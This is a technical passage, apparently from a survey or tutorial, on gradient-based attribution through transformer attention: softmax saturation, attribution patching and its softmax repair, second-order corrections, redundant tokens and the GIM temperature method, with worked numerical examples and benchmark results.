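Masking the first token splits the attention equally between the other two, whose contents cancel, so the output falls from 1.96 to 0. Attention-times-gradient predicts this drop correctly. The score gradient is 50 times too small, because the drop equals the score gradient divided by $1 - a_j$, and $1 - a_j$ is 0.02 here.

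Now suppose all three weight gradients are 2. Masking the first token doesn't change the output, since the head gets the same content from the other two. The score gradient is correctly zero, but attention-times-gradient still gives the token 1.96. That is the correct effect of zeroing its weight, but it is the same whether or not the other tokens could replace the first one. The score gradient distinguishes the two cases, but only as 0.039 against 0, and neither value would be visible on a heat map.

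The small score gradient also distorts comparisons between heads. When the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first token had a score gradient of 0.45, and masking it lowered the output by 0.9. In the saturated head, masking it lowers the output by more than twice as much, but its score gradient is less than a tenth as large. Ranking tokens across heads by score gradient will therefore tend to put those in saturated heads last.

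The score gradient is small because the softmax is nearly flat at this point. It is still the correct slope, but the slope changes once the score has moved far enough:

| First token's score lowered by | Its new weight | Actual loss of output | Loss predicted by the score gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.869 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.108 | 1.74 | 0.24 |
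| 8 | 0.016 | 1.93 | 0.31 |

### Tokens the head ignores

Both attributions are close to zero for the second and third tokens. This describes what the head did reasonably well, because removing either token barely changes the output, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the head began to attend to either one. Raising the third token's score by 4.6 gives it about half the attention and lowers the output from 1.96 to 0.49, whereas the score gradient predicts a fall of only 0.14.

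The third token's weight gradient is 2.96 below the mean, the largest difference in the head, and it disappears from both attributions only because they multiply by a weight of 0.01. To find tokens that get little attention but could matter, one can look at $g_j - \bar g$ before multiplying by anything.

A head can be inactive in this way when nearly all its attention goes to a sink, such as the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that this pattern is stronger in the larger Llama 3.1 models than in the smallest one. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.98 and a weight gradient of 0, and two other tokens have weights of 0.01 each and weight gradients of 3 and 1. Every attribution of either kind is then below 0.04 in magnitude. But if the head stopped attending to the sink and split its attention equally between the other two tokens, the output would rise from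 0.04 to 2.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how far a score must rise to make a small attention weight $a_j$ large when the other scores stay fixed. Let $L = \ln(1/a_j)$ and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. For any positive $t$, a rise of $L + t$ or more brings the weight to at least $\sigma(t)$. A rise of $L - t$ or less leaves it at or below $\sigma(-t - \ln(1 - a_j))$, which is almost $\sigma(-t)$ when the weight is small. For a weight of 0.01, $L$ is 4.6. A rise of 2.6 brings the weight to only 0.12, and a rise of 6.6 brings it to 0.88.

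The distance $L$ grows slowly as the weight shrinks. It is 13.8 at a weight of one in a million, three times its value at 0.01, but with the same weight gradients, the token's score gradient is about 10,000 times smaller. A tiny score gradient is therefore a poor indicator of how far away the change is.

Tanyel and Ayvaz needed this result to explain an odd finding about *activation patching*. In this technique, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace some of its internal activations with their values from a second prompt, and measure how the output changes. One variant learns a single direction and copies only the part of the activation along it. Copying only that part often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does.

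Attention offers one explanation. Suppose a head does not respond to the difference between the two prompts' activations at some position. Copying the whole activation then leaves the score there unchanged, to a first approximation. But copying only the component along a direction halfway between that difference and the score's gradient with respect to the activation can raise the score by up to half the product of their lengths. If the rise is well above $L$, the head starts attending to a position that received almost no attention on either prompt.

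In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, and they patched the activation at the verb after layer 10. Copying the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of switching the whole prompt, while copying only the learned direction produced 86%. When they held the later attention weights at their original values, nearly all of the direction's excess effect disappeared. Across 18,221 locations in six small models, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but kept 90% of the summed effect of copying whole activations.

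These experiments confirm that changes in attention can have large effects even where the ordinary computation makes little use of them. They do not show that the near-zero attributions were wrong about the original prompt. The proof covers only the first block that reads the patched activation, and it treats the normalisation before the head as linear. In the movie review, no head in that block raised its attention to the verb by more than 0.02, and the large rise came later. Across the maps, the predictor that Tanyel and Ayvaz built from the result was no better than simple ones, such as the attention weight, at finding where an effect runs through attention.

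### Why attribution patching misses queries and keys

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch. *Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with an estimate. For an activation $x$ whose value on the second prompt is $x'$, it predicts a change of

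$$(x' - x) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every component at once.

When the patched component is a query or a key, the gradient has to pass through the softmax. The scores are linear in the query if the keys stay fixed, so the estimate for a query works out at

$$\sum_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)\, \Delta z_j$$

where $\Delta z_j$ is the change in the score of token $j$. Attribution patching on queries and keys is thus score attribution with a particular change of score in mind, and it inherits the problem of the flat softmax. *Echo* (2026) proves the general statement. The derivative of a head's output with respect to its query contains the covariance matrix of the softmax as a factor, and this factor vanishes as the attention concentrates on one token.

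Suppose the second prompt's query moves the weights in the saturated example from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. This requires the first token's score to fall by 5.28 relative to the other two. Attribution patching predicts a change of −0.039 × 5.28, or about −0.21. The new output is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the actual change is −1.56.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified this as one of two common reasons why attribution patching overlooks important components. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total far too small.

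The estimate is used to rank all components, and the highest-ranked ones are then checked with real activation patching. Ranking a component too low is worse than ranking it too high, because the component may never be checked, whereas the opposite error adds only one unnecessary run.

The same pair of prompts can give a poor estimate in one direction and a decent one in the other, depending on which prompt the gradient comes from. If we start instead from weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the first token's score gradient is 0.2 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.32. Raising its score by 5.28 gives a predicted change of +1.69, close to the actual +1.56. For larger changes, the estimate from the unsaturated side becomes too high because it keeps growing while the weight cannot exceed 1.

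### Recomputing the softmax

The repair for queries and keys is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use a gradient only for what comes after them. If $a'_j$ are the weights after the patch, Kramár and colleagues estimate the change in the output as

$$\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, g_j$$

In the example, this is −0.78 × 2 + 0.39 × 1 + 0.39 × (−1) = −1.56, which is exact because the later layers are linear.

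The formula's estimate does not depend on the arbitrary zero point of the weight gradients. Both sets of weights sum to one, so the changes in weight sum to zero, and adding a constant $c$ to every weight gradient $g_j$ adds $c \sum_j (a'_j - a_j) = 0$ to the estimate. Subtracting the mean gradient from every $g_j$, for example, leaves the estimate unchanged. Attention-times-gradient changes one weight alone, so its result does depend on the zero point.

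For queries, we compute the new weights by combining the second prompt's queries with the first prompt's keys, which takes about as much computation as the attention step of an ordinary forward pass. Keys seem to require more, because each of the $T$ keys in a text of $T$ tokens can affect $T$ queries, and each of those queries has $T$ weights. The obvious procedure therefore takes on the order of $T^3$ operations per head.

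A shortcut reduces this to $T^2$. Patching the key of token $j$ changes only that token's score for a given query, so the other weights keep their proportions. Only the new weight $a'_j$ is needed, and it follows from

$$\ln\frac{a'_j}{1 - a'_j} = \ln\frac{a_j}{1 - a_j} + \Delta z_j$$

The estimate for that query then simplifies to

$$\frac{a'_j - a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(g_j - \bar g)$$

and one adds these up over all queries. In the example, lowering the first token's score by 5.28 takes its weight to 0.2, and −0.78/0.02 × 0.04 again gives −1.56. Correcting all queries and keys in this way takes less computation than two forward passes of the model.

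This expression also connects the experiments described earlier. If the new weight is zero, it becomes the masking formula with the opposite sign, because it measures a change rather than a loss. If the score changes only slightly, $a'_j - a_j$ is about $a_j(1 - a_j)\Delta z_j$, so the expression is approximately the score gradient times the change in score. It also covers the cases in between, including a rise in the score of an ignored token.

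The formula divides by $1 - a_j$, which is close to zero when token $j$ takes nearly all the attention. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1 and the division fails. Kramár and colleagues therefore work with logarithms, and they compute the log odds of the highest-scoring token directly from the scores.

### Results on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested the repair on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to name the country a city is in. They patched the queries, keys, values and outputs of all heads at every position in a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, using activations from a prompt about Beijing and China. They then compared the true ranking of these components with the ranking from attribution patching.

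In the 12-billion-parameter model, plain attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys. Replacing many of these components substantially changed some attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the low rankings. Recomputing the softmax corrected many of them. A second fix, for cancellation, runs the backward pass once per layer with the gradient through that layer cut, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. It helped further, but on this prompt most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

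They also counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the most important components, including those used for checking. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of components, and the repairs reduced the number further. When they required only 90% of the important components to be found, the components still missed after both repairs were a small minority.

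Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components measured over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt and matters less on average. They recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons measured over many prompts, since the patched activation comes after the neuron's nonlinearity.

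The tests measured rankings, so they don't show how accurate the sizes of the corrected estimates are. The corrected method also did notably worse on one task when the researchers reversed the patching, inserting activations from the original prompt into a run on the other prompt. They had no satisfactory explanation. Whatever the cause, computing the softmax exactly for the patched head doesn't remove other sources of error.

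### Errors from later layers

The corrected estimate still holds the weight gradients constant, even though the weights change a lot. Suppose again that the next layer squares the head's output, so the output in the saturated example is $1.96^2 = 3.84$. The slope there is 3.92, so the corrected estimate is 3.92 × (−1.56) = −6.12, a loss larger than the entire output. The actual change is $0.4^2 - 3.84 = -3.68$.

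Errors of this second kind are the subject of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They conclude that most of attribution patching's error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from the nonlinearity at the patched component itself. For a patch that changes an activation by $\delta$, they add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\nabla y \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

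Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The method computes only the product $H\delta$, using one extra backward pass, and never builds $H$ itself. In the squaring example, applying the correction to the head's output adds $1.56^2 = 2.43$ to −6.12 and gives the exact answer. For large patches, the method also splits $\delta$ into equal steps and repeats the calculation at each one.

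They tested this on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt mentions two people, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should answer "Mary". In other tasks, the model completes a fact or gives a year later than one in the prompt. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

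| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |

The correction usually reduces the error, sometimes by a lot, but a single step can overshoot, and on facts most of the error remains. They count one backward pass per head and prompt for attribution patching, two for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step correction.

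The evidence against local explanations comes from neurons. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output as that neuron's input changes. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Using the neuron's own curvature to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

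This does not contradict the finding about queries and keys. Zhang and Wang patched heads at their outputs, after the softmax and the averaging of values, so the patch's effect on the answer did not pass through the head's own softmax. Their experiments therefore cannot show how much of the error on a query or key comes from that softmax. Recomputing the softmax also differs from correcting with local curvature, because it accounts for how the function behaves over the whole change.

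They did compare their second-order correction with their own version of Kramár and colleagues' query-key repair. On the heads of Pythia-410M, the error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for their version of the repair and 1.0% for the correction. But they describe their version as linearising the softmax in the backward pass, whereas the original repair computes the new weights exactly. The original also leaves the estimates for head outputs unchanged. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the repair works where it was meant to be used.

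Saturation can still cause trouble in the later layers, since they have their own attention heads. Where a softmax is saturated, its first and second derivatives are both close to zero. In the saturated example with linear later layers, where the true change is −1.56, the plain gradient gives −0.21, one second-order step gives −0.73, and five steps give −1.60. If the first token's weight had started at 0.9998 and still fallen to 0.2, with the other two tokens sharing the rest equally, one second-order step would give −0.024 against a true change of −1.60. Taking more steps helps because some of them are taken where the softmax is steep.

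The second derivative may be more useful as a warning here. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and suggest that a ratio above about 0.3 marks an estimate that needs correcting. When only one score changes and the later layers are linear, the ratio is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\Delta z_j|\,|1 - 2a_j|$$

For a weight near 0 or 1, this is about half the change in the score. It is 2.5 in the first saturated example and 5.0 in the second, so it flags both, including the one where a single correction step barely helps. It also flags many harmless estimates. On Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of all those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

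It may be simplest to run the real patch in the worst cases. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that a few components account for most of the error, and that a component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. Its method measures a small, well-chosen set of components exactly on each prompt and uses their errors to adjust the estimates for the rest.

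## Where do they disagree when attention is spread over several tokens?

In a diffuse head, the two attributions can rank the tokens in exactly the same order if the tokens that share the attention carry different content, but one can be a hundred times larger than the other if they carry the same content.

Suppose a head gives 100 tokens a weight of 0.01 each. The weight gradient is 3 for fifty of them, 1 for thirty and −1 for twenty. The mean gradient is 1.6, which is also the output if the later layers are linear.

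| Tokens | Weight gradient | Attention-times-gradient | Score gradient | Loss from masking one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.014 | 0.0141 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.006 | −0.0061 |
| 20 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.026 | −0.0263 |

Because the weights are equal, both attributions depend only on $g_j$ and increase with it, so they rank the tokens the same way from most positive to most negative. The score gradient is within about 1% of the effect of masking a token, whereas it was 50 times too small in the saturated head.

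The two attributions differ by 0.016 for every token, which is the weight times the mean gradient. This offset changes some signs, so attention-times-gradient marks 80 tokens as helpful and the score gradient marks only 50. It also changes rankings by absolute size. The score gradient ranks the 20 harmful tokens first, while attention-times-gradient ranks the 50 most helpful tokens first and ties the harmful tokens with the 30 less helpful ones.

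The two methods can rank tokens differently even when the tokens' weights differ only slightly. Suppose the mean gradient is 1.9, one token has a weight of 0.012 and a weight gradient of 2, and another has a weight of 0.010 and a weight gradient of 2.2. Attention-times-gradient is larger for the first token (0.024 versus 0.022), but the score gradient is larger for the second (0.003 versus 0.0012).

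Masking all fifty best tokens at once lowers the output by 1.4, about twice the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. The separate drops add up to less because, when only one token is masked, about half of its attention moves to the other 49, which are just as good.

### Two tokens with the same content

This effect is much stronger when a few tokens receive nearly all the attention and carry the same information, as might happen when a fact appears twice in a passage. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the weight gradients are 1, 1 and 0, the output is 0.99.

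| Token | Weight | Weight gradient | Attention-times-gradient | Score gradient | Loss from masking it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.0098 |
| Second | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.0098 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.0099 | −0.01 |

Masking the first token barely changes the output, because its attention shifts to the second. Masking both leaves the third token with all the attention, and the output falls from 0.99 to 0. The score gradients roughly match the effect of masking each token alone, but they don't show that the pair is indispensable. The third token's gradient is the largest in absolute size, although that token has 1% of the attention and contributes nothing to the output.

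The cause here is the small gap between the token and its competitors, which is 0.02. The factor $a_j(1 - a_j)$ is 0.25, its maximum, whereas in a saturated head that factor is tiny and is itself the cause. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do for saturated heads, doesn't help when only one key changes, because no change to the first token's score alone can move the output by more than about 0.01.

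A change to the query can move both scores together, and the pair then behaves like a single token with a weight of 0.99. Lowering both scores by 5 reduces the output by 0.59, to 0.40, but the score gradients predict a loss of only 0.05. Recomputing the softmax corrects that estimate.

### When the score gradients vanish

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) call this *attention self-repair* in *GIM*, later retitled *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Here the softmax, rather than a later part of the network, compensates by moving attention to a token with similar content.

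Let $S$ be the set of tokens with substantial attention weights. If these weights sum to almost one and the weight gradients of all tokens in $S$ are close to the same constant, then the score gradient of every token in $S$ is close to zero, even if that constant is large.

The proof is short in the pairwise form of the score gradient. Split the comparisons into those with tokens inside $S$ and those with tokens outside it:

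$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = a_j \sum_{k \in S} a_k (g_j - g_k) + a_j \sum_{k \notin S} a_k (g_j - g_k)$$

The first sum is small because the differences $g_j - g_k$ are nearly zero, and the second is small because the weights $a_k$ are nearly zero, which proves the claim.

The same split gives a bound. If the weight gradients inside $S$ differ by at most $\delta$, the tokens outside $S$ have a total weight of $\eta$, and their weight gradients differ from $g_j$ by at most $D$, then

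$$\left| \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} \right| \le a_j (\delta + \eta D)$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0, $\eta$ is 0.01 and $D$ is 1, so the bound is 0.00495, which equals the score gradient of the first token. The bound also shows that, for the score gradients to stay small, the ignored tokens must not have extreme weight gradients. If the third token's weight gradient were −99, the mean gradient would be zero and the first two tokens would have score gradients of 0.495 each.

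The proposition also covers a saturated head, where $S$ contains one token and there is no other token in $S$ that could differ from it. With redundancy, the gradient can vanish even when no single token dominates.

The parts of the network that produce queries and keys lose credit. A component that writes the fact into the first token's value vector still gets credit in proportion to the attention weight of 0.495, while a component that helps the head attend to that token gets about a hundredth of that.

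### How often it happens

To count such cases in language models, Edin and colleagues looked for attention rows in which several tokens mattered and had similar weight gradients. They set the threshold for mattering at 0.01 and required the coefficient of variation of the weight gradients (standard deviation divided by mean) to be below 0.1. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the setting.

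These cases are a small share of the attention rows in a model. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads, and prompts from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, average 336 tokens, so an average prompt has about 172,000 rows. Even 1,200 cases would be under 1% of them. But the thresholds exclude the many rows that have little effect on the answer. On Llama-3.2 1B, the researchers also tried limits of 0.05 and 0.2 for the coefficient of variation. The looser limit let in more cases, with weaker self-repair, and did not change the findings.

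They then tested whether the tokens can substitute for each other. In each row, they ablated the two largest scores separately and then together. If ablating both causes a larger drop than the two separate drops combined, the tokens act like an OR gate, where either input is enough. They measured the change in $\sum_k a_k g_k$ with the weight gradients held fixed, instead of running the rest of the model, so that later components could not compensate. In Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, the joint drop was consistently larger than the sum of the separate drops, and in some rows much larger.

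The direction of this gap follows partly from algebra. With fixed weight gradients, the masking formulas are exact, and the joint loss is larger whenever both score gradients are positive, because masking the pair divides both gradients by $1 - a_1 - a_2$, while masking each token separately divides them by $1 - a_1$ and $1 - a_2$. The useful finding is therefore how large the gap gets in real models. The test stops at the head, so it doesn't measure how much the model's final answer would change.

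Masking tokens in pairs can miss redundancy among three or more. If three tokens with the same content have weights of 0.33 each and a fourth, useless token has 0.01, masking any two of the three lowers the output by only 0.02, while masking all three lowers it by 0.99. The later version of the paper repeats the test with three scores and finds self-repair again.

### A higher temperature in the backward pass

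The remedy of Edin and colleagues leaves the model's predictions alone and changes only how gradients pass back through the softmax. They recompute the attention weights with every score divided by a temperature $T$, which makes the weights more even, and use the new weights in the formula for the score gradient:

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}, \qquad \tilde a_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k \tilde a_k g_k \Big)$$

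The weight gradients $g_j$ still come from the layers above. At $T = 2$, the new weights are proportional to the square roots of the old ones.

| Token | Weight | Weight at $T = 2$ | Score gradient | Temperature-adjusted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.495 | 0.467 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| Second | 0.495 | 0.467 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.066 | −0.010 | −0.062 |

The true derivative of a softmax with temperature 2 has an extra factor of 1/2, which would give the first token 0.015. The method deliberately leaves this factor out, according to a comment in the code of PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction models, and the researchers' own code does the same. The adjusted number comes from applying the ordinary formula to a flatter attention pattern, so it isn't the exact derivative of anything the model computes.

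The adjustment makes the first two gradients six times larger, but they are still only a sixteenth of attention-times-gradient, and even an infinite temperature would raise them to just 0.111. The adjustment gives more weight to tokens whose content differs, so it works only when such a token is present. If the third token were masked, its weight would be exactly zero at every temperature, and the gradients of the two identical tokens would stay at zero.

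The method has side effects in heads without redundancy. In the running example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and weight gradients of 2, 1 and −1, the second token's gradient changes from −0.03 to +0.035, although masking that token would improve the output. In the saturated head, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first token's gradient rises from 0.039 to 0.280. The method therefore increases credit lost to saturation as well as credit lost to redundancy, and we cannot tell from a better benchmark score which of the two was responsible. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace the improvement to self-repair, because the temperature also changes the gradients in other ways.

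The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes two further changes. It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant in the backward pass, so that the rescaling described by Rushing and Nanda cannot hide a component's effect. It also adopts AttnLRP's rule of halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Inside attention, the gradient to a value passes through one such product, while the gradient to a query or key passes through two. The researchers' package, *gim-explain* on PyPI, therefore scales value gradients by 0.5 and query and key gradients by 0.25, with a default temperature of 2.

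These scalings partly undo the effect of the temperature. In the example, the temperature makes the gradient reaching the first token's key six times larger, but the division rule halves it relative to the gradient reaching the value, so the net increase is about threefold.

### What the benchmarks measure

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well a method finds the parts of a model that carry out a task. The benchmark keeps the components or connections that the method ranks highest and replaces the rest with their values from a second prompt. It then measures what fraction of the original logit gap between the right and wrong answers remains. The score is the area under the curve of this fraction against circuit size, from 0.1% to 100% of the model. GIM averaged 2.13. The best competing method based on *integrated gradients*,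 which averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, reached 1.56, and plain attribution patching of the connections reached 0.93.

A score above 1 means that, averaged over sizes, the selected parts produce a larger gap between the answers than the whole model does. A method can achieve this by leaving out parts that work against the right answer. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) criticises the score because a very high value at one size can hide a poor value at another. It adds that large circuits dominate the area, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from sizes between half the model and all of it.

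Their own method now leads the benchmark's official ranking, which uses a secret test set, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns one score per component by gradient descent. Each training step sets a random budget for how much of the model to keep and blends the remaining activations with those from the second prompt. The amounts kept must sum to the budget, so raising one component's score reduces how much of the others is kept, much as in attention. As a result, the first training step amounts to gradient times input with the average subtracted. All components start with equal scores, so subtracting the average does not change their order, as with the 100 equal tokens. Later steps can respond to how components work together, because the method always replaces many of them at once.

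Arora and colleagues compared how different methods rank whole components. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with theirs about the MLP blocks, which process each position separately, but not about the attention heads. Differences in benchmark scores may therefore have little to do with the attention softmax. GIM also changes gradients outside attention, so its lead over plain attribution patching doesn't show how much the temperature contributes.

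Tests on input tokens separate the three changes better. The first version of the GIM paper compares them on six datasets by replacing tokens with a space and measuring the relative drop in the output. *Comprehensiveness* is the average drop when the highest-ranked tokens are replaced first, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the average drop when the lowest-ranked tokens are replaced first, so lower is better. The table shows the published results averaged over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

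| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| With constant normalisation and division by two | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| With the higher temperature as well (GIM) | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The other two changes account for most of the gain. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, gradient times input had an average comprehensiveness of 0.34. Adding only the temperature gave 0.33, adding only constant normalisation gave 0.40, and adding only division by two gave 0.49. Constant normalisation and division by two together gave 0.67, with or without the temperature.

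For some models the temperature mattered more. It improved the sufficiency of Qwen-2.5 3B on the hate speech dataset HateXplain from 0.91 to 0.51, but lowered the comprehensiveness of Qwen-2.5 1.5B on FEVER from 0.62 to 0.51. Edin and colleagues noticed that the smaller Qwen model has gradients about a hundred times larger than the other models, but could not show that this was the cause. Gradient size alone seems an unlikely explanation, because multiplying every gradient by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

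The exact temperature made little difference on some datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average comprehensiveness was 0.66 at a temperature of 2 and 0.65 at 100. At 100, the backward pass treats attention as almost uniform, so the score gradients within a row depend almost entirely on the weight gradients. The ranking is still about as good, which suggests that, at least on BoolQ, the details of the softmax derivative matter little once the other two changes are in place.

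### Joint or single effects

Whether GIM corrects an error or measures something different depends on what the gradient is supposed to estimate. For the first of the two identical tokens, the ordinary score gradient gives the correct slope, and the masking experiment confirms that the model barely needs that token. The gradient is too small only if it is meant to measure how much attention to both tokens together mattered.

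Edin and colleagues argue for the second reading with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so removing one would not save him, yet both soldiers are responsible. They argue that each token that was already contributing likewise deserves credit, even if the other could have been enough alone.

They exclude backups that start to contribute only after something else has failed. If the assassins had missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand and he had later died of cancer, nobody would say that both the shooting and the cancer killed him. The temperature adjustment does not preserve this distinction well, because it raises the weights of tokens that had received little attention. In the example, it enlarges the third token's gradient sixfold, the same as for the two tokens that were contributing most.

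The later version of the paper lists as a limitation that GIM assumes a perturbation affects all the interacting scores. This assumption is reasonable for a component that shapes the query or writes the same feature into several keys, but it is wrong for an edit to one of two copies of a fact. GIM can therefore overstate how much deleting a single sentence would change the answer.

The circuit benchmark and the token tests above measure joint effects because they remove many things together. An attribution that gives two duplicates low credit therefore does badly once both are gone. In the two-token example, the ordinary score gradient would do well on a test that masked one token at a time.

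Attention-times-gradient's credits for the two tokens sum to 0.99, which matches the drop in output from masking both only because the third token's weight gradient is zero. If that gradient were 0.8, the two tokens would still get 0.495 each, but masking both would lower the output only from 0.998 to 0.8, a drop of 0.198. The drop is smaller because masking moves the attention to the third token, whose weight gradient is now almost as large as theirs.

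One way to divide the joint drop from masking both tokens is to average each token's drop over the two orders of removal. In the original example, masking the first token causes a drop of 0.0098 if it is masked first and 0.98 if the second is already masked, an average of 0.495. With the third token's weight gradient at 0.8, the average is 0.099. In both cases, the two tokens' averages sum to the joint drop, and adding a constant to all the values does not change the averages.

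For larger groups, testing every combination becomes impractical. Arora and colleagues note that fully describing how $n$ components act together would take $2^n$ runs of the model. Within a single head, though, a researcher who suspects that two or three tokens are duplicates can estimate the effect of masking every combination of them from one backward pass, because the masking formula also covers groups.

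## Should the backward pass go through the softmax at all?

To attribute an output to the input tokens, the backward pass has to continue past the attention head. It can reach a token's vector by two routes, through the token's value or through its key. A researcher can follow both routes, or treat the attention weights as constants and follow only the value route. The second option, called *freezing attention*, leaves the softmax out of the backward pass.

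### Credit for what the head carried

As before, let $u$ be the gradient of the explained output with respect to the head's output, $o = \sum_k a_k v_k$. If the weights are constants, the gradient with respect to the value vector of token $j$ is $a_j u$. Multiplying it by the value vector gives

$$v_j \cdot (a_j u) = a_j (u \cdot v_j) = a_j g_j$$

So gradient times input on the values equals attention times gradient. Freezing this head's attention weights doesn't change the gradient at the value vector, because a head's values don't affect its own weights. It can change the gradient at the token's vector, one step further back, because it removes the path through the key. Freezing the later layers as well can change the incoming gradient $u$, but the identity holds for any $u$.

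Going one step further back, to the token's vector $x_j$, has the added benefit of removing any value bias from the result. If the head adds a value bias $b$, so that $v_j = W x_j + b$, then gradient times input on $x_j$ is $a_j(g_j - u \cdot b)$. This doesn't depend on how the model divides a constant between its value and output biases.

Freezing the attention weights omits the reason the head attended where it did. Suppose a prompt states that Ann has a cat and Ben has a dog, then asks what Ben has. At the end of the prompt, a head puts 0.95 of its attention on "dog" and 0.05 on "cat". The output being explained is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat", and its gradients with respect to the two weights are 1 and −1, so the output is 0.9. With attention frozen, "dog" gets an attribution of 0.95 and "cat" gets −0.05. The name in the question gets no attribution through this head, even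 though asking about Ann instead would swap the two weights and change the output to −0.9.

Backpropagating through the softmax gives the name far too little credit, because the head is nearly saturated. The two scores differ by 2.94, and gradient times input on the query is 0.95 × 0.05 × 2.94 × 2 = 0.28, while the actual change is 1.8. Recomputing the weights exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, gives the full 1.8. Attribution graphs, which trace an answer through a model's internal features, also freeze attention, so they omit effects that act through the attention weights.

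### The value part and the score part

The exact gradient that Lopardo and colleagues derive for a one-layer sentiment classifier shows what freezing removes. For one head, and for any token other than the one that supplies the query, the gradient with respect to the token's embedding $e_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_j} = a_j W_V^\top u + a_j (g_j - \bar g)\, \frac{W_K^\top q}{\sqrt d}$$

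where $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the query. The first term keeps the weights fixed. The second is the score gradient times the direction in which the embedding would have to move to raise the token's score. It vanishes if the token's value equals the head's output, in which case freezing attention loses nothing.

Both terms contain the factor $a_j$. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why gradients correlate with attention weights, though they warn that it may not hold in deeper models.

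Their classifier has no biases in its queries, keys or values. Taking the dot product with $e_j$ therefore turns the first term into $a_j g_j$ and the second into $z_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)$. A token's full gradient times input is attention-times-gradient plus score-times-gradient. For "The plot dragged", with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and weight gradients of 0, 1 and 4, this gives:

| Token | Value part | Score part | Full gradient times input | Loss from masking |
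|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| plot | 0.30 | −0.56 | −0.26 | −0.73 |
| dragged | 2.40 | 1.40 | 3.80 | 1.95 |
| Sum | 2.70 | 0.84 | 3.54 | |

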